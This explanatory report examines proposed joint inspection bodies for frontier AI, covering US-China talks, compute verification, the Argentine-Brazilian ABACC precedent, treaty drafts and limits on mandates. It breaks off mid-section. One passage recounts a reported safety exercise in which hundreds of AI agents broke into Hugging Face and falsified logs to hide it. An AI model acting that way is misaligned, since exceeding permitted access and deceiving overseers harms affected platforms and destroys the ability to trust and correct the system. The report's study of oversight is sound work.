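# Joint inspection bodies for frontier AI: limited mandates, time limits and non-intervention undertakings

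## What a joint inspection body would check, and where governments stand

A joint inspection body is an organisation that two or more governments set up to check, on site, whether each of them is keeping an agreement. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have counted missiles and weighed nuclear material for decades. In 2025 and 2026 researchers, and later some governments, proposed similar bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026 no governments had set up such a body for AI.

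A state that wants to inspect a rival's AI laboratories will normally have to open its own. It may fear that foreign inspectors will learn trade secrets, stay longer than the agreement requires or interfere with the laboratories' work. Negotiators can address those fears with a closed list of what the inspection body may check and see, an expiry date, and promises by inspectors and governments not to intervene in what they inspect. The drawbacks of these limits depend on what there is to check, and so on how companies make AI models.

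### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Developers begin with pre-training. The model's weights start at random values. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the true continuation would have scored higher. It repeats this over trillions of words. This can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and draw as much electricity as a town. The finished weights take up far less space. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fit on one portable drive, so an inspector has a fair chance of finding a training run but very little chance of finding a copy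 of the weights.

Engineers often measure compute, the processing that goes into a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. If 10,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, they perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement might cap this total for any single training run, since a large run needs a building, a power supply and purchased chips, all of which inspectors could look for. But 5,000 of the same chips reach the same total in 232 days, so an inspector who only counts chips cannot tell whether a developer has kept to the cap. The inspector also needs to know how long the chips ran and what they were running.

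Post-training turns this text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Staff show the model examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks many thousands of times while a scoring program reinforces whatever led to success. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training can run on smaller, scattered groups of chips, and a developer can repeat it for months on a model pre-trained long ago. A cap on pre-training alone would still allow this, so an agreement might also cap post-training or forbid particular kinds of it, such as training a model to break into computers. A ban on particular kinds is much harder to check than a cap, because the inspector has to learn what the training is for.

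A joint inspection body could also check how companies use their models internally. A company's staff usually work with a new model before any customer does. They test it, have it write code and use it for research on its successor, and harm can occur during this work. VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, recounted a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and had tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Rules that applied only to released models would not have covered that case. Rules for internal use might require developers to isolate a model from the internet during tests, or to give notice before they let it do AI research on its own.

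A company can release a model by selling access while keeping the weights on its own servers (a closed model) or by publishing the weights (an open model), which it cannot undo. Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press wrote in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that most American frontier models are closed, while China is pursuing wide adoption of cheaper open-source models. An agreement might require outside testing before release. For an open model, that test would be the last useful chance to check the model, whereas the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it after release.

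The companies that do this work at the frontier are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba trailing them. The chips they use can be in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese entities can rent time on in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An inspection body that could visit only sites in the United States and China would miss training on rented chips in a third country.

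### Basic terms

Suppose two governments, the *parties* to an agreement, agree that neither will let a company start a pre-training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without first telling the other. A run of that size would take 116 days on 100,000 of the chips in the example above.

*Verification* means gathering evidence and judging whether a party complies. Analysts abroad might compare satellite pictures of a country's data centres with chip sales and electricity use, and conclude that no undeclared training run took place. *Inspection* is the part of verification done on site, where a team enters a data centre, counts the chips and reads the records of how long they ran.

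The *mandate* is the written list of what the body may check, by what means and with what powers. A narrow one might let inspectors count chips and read power records at twelve listed data centres, but bar them from source code. The *term* is the fixed period, say five years, after which the body or its powers expire unless the parties renew them. A *sunset* ends only one obligation or power on a stated date. For example, the FLOP limit could lapse after two years while the body continued its other work.

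A *non-intervention undertaking* is a promise by inspectors or states not to direct, hamper, exploit or sabotage what they inspect, and not to meddle in a party's internal affairs. For example, an inspector who has made this promise must not tell engineers at home about a flaw in a company's training method, or delay the visit so that the company misses a launch date.

A joint inspection body has to see enough for each party to believe its findings, but not so much that a party refuses to let it in. Counting chips at twelve sites would reveal almost none of a company's secrets, but the other government would wonder whether there was an undisclosed thirteenth site. Full access to code, training data and weights would settle many more questions, but it would also show a competitor how to build the model. Many intermediate levels of access are possible, though even limited evidence can reveal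 sensitive information. For example, records that prove a training run stayed under a cap may also show how efficiently the developer trains.

American officials have already raised both problems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, says nobody could verify Chinese compliance. Trump objects to letting China see American AI work. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

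### What the United States and China have agreed

After the leaders met in Beijing in May, Chinese officials said the US and China would pursue a dialogue on AI, but the Associated Press judged that little had come of it by mid-September. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) noted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

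Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and each government published its own account of the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each account. The two passages match closely, with a few differences.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
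| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The name came from Trump. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and that the White House recorded Xi's agreement to "super intelligence". Beijing's own English text kept "AI". The wording of the date may matter more, because "by November" allows an earlier meeting and "in November" does not. The Korea Times took the American wording to refer to the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

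Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would warrant using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital.

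Triolo added that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. So even a hotline raises a milder form of the problem inspectors face. But it is much less intrusive than inspection, because each government chooses what to report and the other has no right to inspect.

Bessent went a little further on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A joint body might one day check pre-release testing, but Bessent described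 each country telling the other how it tests, with its own staff still doing the testing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua also reported that the two leaders would draw up an action plan for relations in general. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

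Also on 20 November, Bessent gave the only specific detail, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account referred to human control over AI but mentioned no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz also noted that President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. It asked whether one commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether somebody would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how the understanding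 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

This would be among the hardest to inspect of the things the two presidents have discussed. The evidence is in command systems that no army shows a rival, and a record of a human pressing a button does not prove that the human made the decision.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither WGCU nor The Straits Times mentioned a separate session of officials in its summit coverage. If the presidents' own conversation counts as the promised exchange, both governments kept to their dates. Nothing in the September texts, Bessent's speech or the reports from Shenzhen gives either side the right to visit a laboratory or data centre in the other country.

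### Why both governments resist binding restraint

The American objection is mostly about keeping the lead over China in AI. Trump puts that lead at a year or more and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent said the same month, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. Sacks has said that China already rejected a slowdown, though the Associated Press quoted no Chinese official saying so.

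A second American objection is to international authority itself. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). VOA reported that he repeated the point in Shenzhen but also said of the technology that "we have to watch it". This objection applies more strongly to a large international organisation than to an arrangement between two states, and Trump has described his guardrails as a matter for "the two of us".

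The US administration prefers voluntary commitments at home. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies signed a White House accord in September, and officials met them on 3 December to set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor for model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The auditors will work for the companies, and China is not part of the accord.

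Beijing's complaint is about who would set the terms. In a September essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on China's purchases of advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, as Broadband Breakfast reported. An account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own companies. The chip rules of 16 November probably made matters worse. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them.

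China has its own reasons to want insight into American models. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as a danger to the country's critical infrastructure. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that the two capitals should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. These statements suggest that the Chinese position, at least as officials have stated it, leaves more room for reciprocal limits than for limits tied to export controls, but they are not an offer to admit inspectors.

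### Calls for an international body

China already has its own organisation to promote, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Some observers saw it as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Asia Times (2026) reported AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, which would match the 29 members if that figure includes China. The Associated Press described the organisation's purpose as promoting global AI governance and mentioned no inspection role. The United States is unlikely to accept inspectors from it.

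On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, came closer to proposing an inspection body in a joint statement that the Dutch government published. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release and assessment by outside experts with sufficient access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to consider founding an international body that would write standards, verify compliance and convene governments once AI systems reach capability levels agreed in advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

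The signatories left open whether "verify compliance" would involve visits to laboratories. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. Without the United States and China, such a body could still write standards, but it would have no right to enter most of the places where companies train frontier models.

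On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request in an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They asked for an international body to oversee standards for containing such systems and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public. They wrote that developers should at first cut frontier models off from outside networks and submit to independent oversight, because voluntary commitments are not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An inspector could at least check that a model is disconnected from outside networks by looking at cables and network settings, without reading any weights.

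Support for a new body is uneven even among governments that have called for one. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, signed the September statement. But a few days before the scientists published their letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

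## Who does the inspecting

Before a government lets inspectors into a laboratory or data centre, it will want to know who employs them and who can send them home. Past agreements have used three models. In party-on-party inspection, each state sends its own officials to check the other. An international inspectorate has permanent staff who work for an organisation of many states. A joint agency is run by two states, which govern it as equals and each supply half its staff.

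The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, watching every truck that came out, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. In this kind of arrangement, each government chooses, pays and can recall its own inspectors, though the host can normally reject particular people. The American government could believe the reports from Votkinsk because Americans had written them, but a third government had less reason to, since one superpower's accusation against the other might have been motivated by their rivalry.

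The best-known inspectorate is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 100 inspectors, who are international civil servants. In such bodies, the head hires and can dismiss the inspectors, and the member states share the cost. An inspectorate's finding is harder to reject as one rival's propaganda. But a suspicious government has to rely on inspectors it did not choose, some of whom may be its rival's citizens.

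### What earlier treaties chose

Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted how often negotiators chose each kind of inspector, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms (arrangements for checking on a party) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their study, published in June 2026, came out of a two-day research sprint that April on datasets from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It separates inspectors sent by another party from institutional inspectors, who come either from an organisation the treaty creates or from an existing one, such as the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

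Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the gap to coordination. If every state inspects every other, *n* states have *n*(*n* − 1) inspecting relationships, which is 2 for two states but 420 for the 21 countries that signed the Dutch-published statement in September. They also cite the credibility of a neutral secretariat as an advantage of institutional inspection.

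The post gives percentages without counts. If the percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, the only whole numbers that fit are 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms with institutional inspectors and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The bilateral figure is therefore probably based on three cases, and one more would raise it to 6.6%. One treaty can also contribute several mechanisms, so the 99 are less informative than 99 separate agreements would be.

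Even reliable counts would show only what governments were willing to sign, not which inspectors caught more cheating, and they would leave out negotiations that failed. They also can't separate the effect of having two parties from the effect of who the parties were. The bilateral treaties the post names were all between Washington and Moscow, which were rich enough to run their own inspections and had strong reasons to distrust anyone else's. That also makes these treaties a fair guide to what the United States and China might accept.

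Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI inspectorate should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute. But the use of remote monitoring may explain the choice of inspector, rather than the reverse, because states that have already accepted permanent cameras may prefer a neutral organisation to run them.

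They also report that all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors) are in bilateral treaties, but this needs checking. A 2025 draft agreement on AI by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is open to every state. The Uppsala database may leave that treaty out, perhaps because it has never entered into force.

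On this evidence the Uppsala group proposes a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, with three layers:

- A global monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and whatever measurements companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit when the network found an anomaly or a party asked, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
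- A sufficiently large compute anomaly would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, with no state having to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger addresses a real weakness in formal challenge inspections, which governments rarely request when the suspect has a great power behind it. But somebody has to calibrate the trigger, and the group leaves that to later work. If it is too sensitive, inspectors will spend their time on cloud companies that were just having a busy month, and if it is too lax, a careful violator will avoid setting it off. The United States and China would also have to give up their say over when inspectors arrive, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to.

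The group itself names three ways in which arms control is a poor guide. One is pay and tenure, discussed below under recruitment. The other two concern the work. A chemical inspector can check for sarin, which has no civilian use, but an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. And the procedures that the chemical weapons treaty introduced in 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually.

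### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The closest thing to a standing inspection body of two states is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Marco Marzo, one of its Brazilian officers, described its history in a 1996 talk that appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*. Both countries had plants for enriching uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. They signed a cooperation agreement in 1980, and in the late 1980s each let the other's specialists visit its enrichment plant. In mid-1990 their technicians began writing common rules for nuclear accounting. The technicians expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, and nobody had mentioned a new organisation to them.

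Those reciprocal inspections began at the end of 1990, after a presidential declaration at Foz do Iguaçu and some months before there was a joint agency to administer them. In July 1991 the two governments signed the agreement that created ABACC, which took over the inspections.

ABACC's governing Commission has two Argentine and two Brazilian members. In 1996 they were the head of each country's nuclear authority and an official from each foreign ministry. A Secretariat under the Commission does the daily work. An Argentine and a Brazilian alternated yearly as its Secretary, and each technical area had one officer from each country. ABACC still describes its technical sectors as shared in this way.

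ABACC could call on about 70 inspectors, half from each country, whose regular jobs were in reactors, fuel plants or government offices. The governments suggested names, the Commission approved a list, and the Secretariat chose people from it for each visit. Each government had two votes on the Commission, so neither could add or remove a name by outvoting the other. Teams usually paired a nuclear accounting specialist, who checked books and measurements, with someone who knew that type of plant well enough to notice an undeclared design change.

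The two countries paid the inspectors' salaries, while ABACC paid their travel and a good daily allowance. ABACC's own officers earned about twice the usual salary for a comparable post, and the Brazilians among them paid no tax at home. Marzo thought the pay helped keep them independent. ABACC's 1996 budget, excluding the inspectors' salaries, was $3.5 million.

ABACC sends Brazilians to inspect in Argentina and Argentines to inspect in Brazil, which it says keeps the results impartial. National loyalty, a worry in an international inspectorate, is useful here because an Argentine who overlooked a Brazilian bomb programme would be endangering Argentina. Laboratories in one country also analysed the samples that inspectors took in the other. When ABACC planned a surprise visit to the Brazilian enrichment plant, which stood on a navy base, Marzo's Argentine counterpart organised it, and Marzo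 learned the date only afterwards. The operator could delay the inspectors at the gate for two hours at most.

Marzo also described a case in which an operator refused to give inspectors some information they had asked for, and they reported that they could draw no conclusion about the plant. The Secretary faxed the four Commission members. One of them told his foreign minister, who told the president, and the president ordered the information handed over. ABACC had it within a week. Marzo thought the IAEA would have taken years, because its Board of Governors might not meet for three months.

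The speed came from a president who wanted the agency to succeed. The Commission's rules, as Marzo described them, had no way to break a deadlock if the president had sided with the operator. Marzo conceded that he could not point to any article giving ABACC the right to follow up a suspicious press report, though he was sure he would get access if he had a good reason. He did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad. He was an insider speaking after four good years, and ABACC's website now lists him and an Argentine colleague at the head of the Secretariat.

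Two states that check only each other can also agree to overlook something. The IAEA therefore inspects too, under a four-party agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC. The agreement required both bodies to reach independent conclusions and to avoid duplicating work, aims that Marzo found hard to reconcile. Sometimes five or six inspectors crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring equipment from Vienna, and borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. The two bodies now inspect jointly.

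In 2016 ABACC made 55 inspections in Argentina and 56 in Brazil and found no sign that anyone had diverted nuclear material, according to ABACC (2017). Weak inspections could also produce a clean record, but the IAEA's separate checks make it much more likely that both countries were honest.

### Designs for AI

AI Frontiers' essay *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (5 August 2026) describes whole-lab inspection, a very intrusive form of party-on-party inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, where they could question staff and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to the essay, companies already log most of this, so giving inspectors access would mostly mean granting permissions. The inspectors would see about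 as much as the company's head of security but could not operate anything.

That would let inspectors check rules that can't be verified by counting chips. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, for example, they could look at the jobs using the most compute and ask the engineers what each one was for. The essay plays down the risk to trade secrets because rival states can steal them anyway. It does not specify who would appoint, pay or recall the inspectors, or who would resolve disputes. It cites as precedent Russian and American officers counting warheads at each other's bases, which suggests that each government would be responsible for its own people. It also has inspectors disallowing the deployment of a model, which would require more than read-only access.

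*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put American and Chinese inspectors inside a formal organisation. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably wipe out humanity. The draft agreement would ban training above a compute threshold, possibly for decades.

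An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would govern the agreement and take new decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checking. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council's members would pay for its regular budget. To help keep inspection procedures up to date, the Director-General could tighten certain rules at once in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them.

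National inspectors would do most of the inspecting. A training run above a lower compute threshold would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present in the facility, and either side could withhold it. The two governments would also place auditors in high-risk organisations and interview researchers. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered, so neither would need to trust its judgement. Both the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection would have to approve the team.

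Scher and colleagues also require the Council's consensus before any challenge inspection can start, with no exception for a member whose own territory is in question. China and the United States could therefore each block a challenge inspection on their own soil, but could still send inspectors to a third country that has no vote. The draft partly makes up for this by keeping people from both countries at declared sites all the time, but challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites. The Uppsala trigger, by contrast, would take the decision away from governments altogether.

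The MIRI draft takes up the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website has a many-state version of the same idea, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the parties for two-year terms. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or remove the Director-General. All parties fund the organisation, on a scale derived from the UN's. The organisation's own staff do the monitoring and share what they learn about a declared training run only if it breaks the treaty. If all 15 members voted, eight could send inspectors to the United States over its objection. This makes the inspections more credible to other states, but would also make the treaty much harder to get approved in Washington or Beijing.

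Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national regulators. Governments would first make their own companies report large training runs and, in time, accept data centre audits. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, would evaluate models and build up their existing network, and governments would agree safeguards at AI summits. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether national regimes met those safeguards. International audits and inspections of data centres would come only in the last phase, as a trial. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

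Each step of the gradual path is useful even if the next one never happens, and officials would learn how to inspect at home before they tried it abroad. But when Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order set reporting rules for large training runs, and the United States now relies on voluntary commitments. The network of institutes consisted of the United States and its partners, without China. China already objects to American chip controls and might see a certificate for importing chips as another such control.

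Evaluators embedded in laboratories would have much the same access as whole-lab inspectors, but they would be there because the company agreed. Amodei's September essay proposed an independent evaluator inside the laboratory with employee-level access to training, and checkpoints that apply once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a continuing role. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but mainly where a company offers a service to the public. Beijing could rely on very little of what an American evaluator in an American company reported. But the evaluators would learn how to check a training run from the inside, and a later joint body could hire them.

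| Design | Who inspects | Who controls the inspectors | Who could stop a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection (AI Frontiers) | American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies | Presumably each government | Either government, by withdrawing access |
| Two-power draft (Scher and colleagues) | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body coordinating | Each government, and a council of the two | Either power, for a challenge inspection |
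| Many-state draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | An international staff | A Director-General who answers to a 15-seat council | A majority of the council, for a challenge inspection |
| Gradual path (Belfield) | National regulators, later an international agency | National governments at first | A state that stays out, at the price of chip imports |
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Independent evaluators | Their own organisation | The company |

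### Finding and paying the inspectors

Whoever runs the body will compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors on the engineers' pay would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. Two large governments could easily afford that, but an international organisation would find it awkward to pay an inspector several times what it pays its director. The pool is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so a hundred inspectors of that quality would equal one in fifty of them.

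Retaining inspectors would also be hard. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and the Uppsala group says this has caused a loss of expertise that an AI body should avoid. But at the group's own rate of change, AI capability would go through three to fourteen cycles in seven years, and an inspector who had not trained a model since joining might no longer recognise a suspicious one. Party-on-party inspection makes it easier to keep skills current, because governments can bring people in for short postings.

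ABACC chose to borrow working experts for a few days at a time. In AI, this would mean, for example, that a Google engineer inspects Alibaba and then returns to work at Google. Argentina and Brazil could accept borrowed inspectors partly because they had few commercial plants and a nuclear community in which, according to Marzo, everybody knew everybody. American and Chinese AI companies compete for the same customers, so a joint body would probably have to rely on former employees and academics, with a waiting period before any of them could join a competitor.

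AI tools could reduce the number of people needed. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use a company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to search its records for violations. Outside agents would be better, because a company set on cheating could tamper with its own.

### Two rivals or many states

If only the United States and China take part, party-on-party inspection with a small joint secretariat seems the best fit. Each government would believe its own inspectors, and neither would have to trust an organisation in which the other had influence. The secretariat would keep the lists of inspectors and sites, write the common procedures and record what each side had asked for and received. The two countries could easily adopt several of ABACC's practices. For example, one country's officers could plan surprise visits to the other's sites, and its technicians could check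 the measurements.

ABACC's political setting would be much harder to reproduce. Argentina and Brazil had spent ten years getting to know each other's programmes before the first inspection, and each had a national nuclear authority that already dealt with the operators and that the agency could draw on. The United States has no federal regulator with comparable powers over AI laboratories, so American officials might have to demand access for Chinese inspectors that they did not have themselves. Congress would need to pass a law before the United States could keep its side of the agreement.

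Having states inspect each other becomes unworkable as more of them join, and many governments that would admit a neutral team might not want American or Chinese officials in their data centres. Access to those data centres matters even to an agreement between two powers, because companies can rent chips in third countries. An international inspectorate is the obvious choice for a treaty of many states, provided that the United States and China both admit its inspectors.

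The two arrangements can also be set up one after the other. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other at the end of 1990, and their four-party agreement with the IAEA took effect on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1994). Brazil's Congress took two years to approve it, and Marzo was glad of the delay because it gave ABACC time to learn the work before the IAEA's inspectors arrived.

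## Limits on what the body may check

Governments that admit inspectors will want to know beforehand what the inspectors may ask to see, whoever employs them. The mandate is supposed to settle this, but sooner or later an inspector will want a record or a room that the drafters did not think of. Whether the inspector may see it then depends partly on international law and partly on who makes the final decision inside the body.

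### Granted and implied powers

An international organisation has only the powers that its member states give it, which lawyers call attributed powers. Treaties rarely list these powers in full, so the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has had to decide how far they extend.

The International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, held that an international organisation also has the powers that follow "by necessary implication" from its duties. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after an armed group in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. It asked whether the UN could claim compensation from the state responsible, though the UN Charter had no clause on such claims. The Court answered that it could, reasoning that the UN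 could hardly send people into dangerous places if it could not make claims on their behalf afterwards. Judge Green Hackworth dissented in part. He would have implied a power only where the UN needed it to use a power that the Charter expressly granted.

But in 1996 the Court declined, by eleven votes to three, to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law. The judges agreed that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. However, doctors can treat and prevent those effects whether or not the weapons are legal, so the question lay outside the WHO's work. Under what the Court called the "principle of speciality", states set up each organisation for a particular common purpose, and its powers are limited to that purpose.

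Suppose a treaty lets inspectors verify that no training run at a declared site exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but lists only chip counts as a permitted check. The inspectors could argue that this task implies access to records of how long the chips ran. They would have a much weaker case for reading the company's tests of whether its model gives bad medical advice. Now suppose the treaty's stated purpose is to prevent an unsafe AI race. Access to information about almost anything a laboratory does, including its hiring plans, might be essential to that purpose. A closed list of checks therefore gives little protection if the treaty also states a sweeping purpose.

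The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a broad purpose. Each party must prevent the development of superintelligence and must not permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. The draft defines dangerous AI activities through its later articles, but the technical body's work can extend the definition. A government that wanted to limit the body tightly would ask for a purpose clause that refers only to the listed limits.

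The two opinions were advisory, and most arguments over a mandate never reach a court. In practice the head of the body and its governing council decide what the treaty allows. The Court also accepts an organisation's practice as a guide to what its treaty means. If inspectors have made the same request for ten years without objection, a party that then refuses will find it harder to argue that they never had the right to make it. Inspectors' powers have less room to grow this way when the parties inspect each other directly, because there is no organisation to hold implied powers and the host can tell the other side's officials that the treaty does not cover their request.

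### Why inspection bodies outgrow their mandates

Political scientists often describe an international organisation as an agent of several principals, its member states. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) sets out this account. States delegate because a specialised staff can do some work better than the states can separately. But the staff then know more about the work than the states do and have their own preferences, so they can drift towards the policy they favour.

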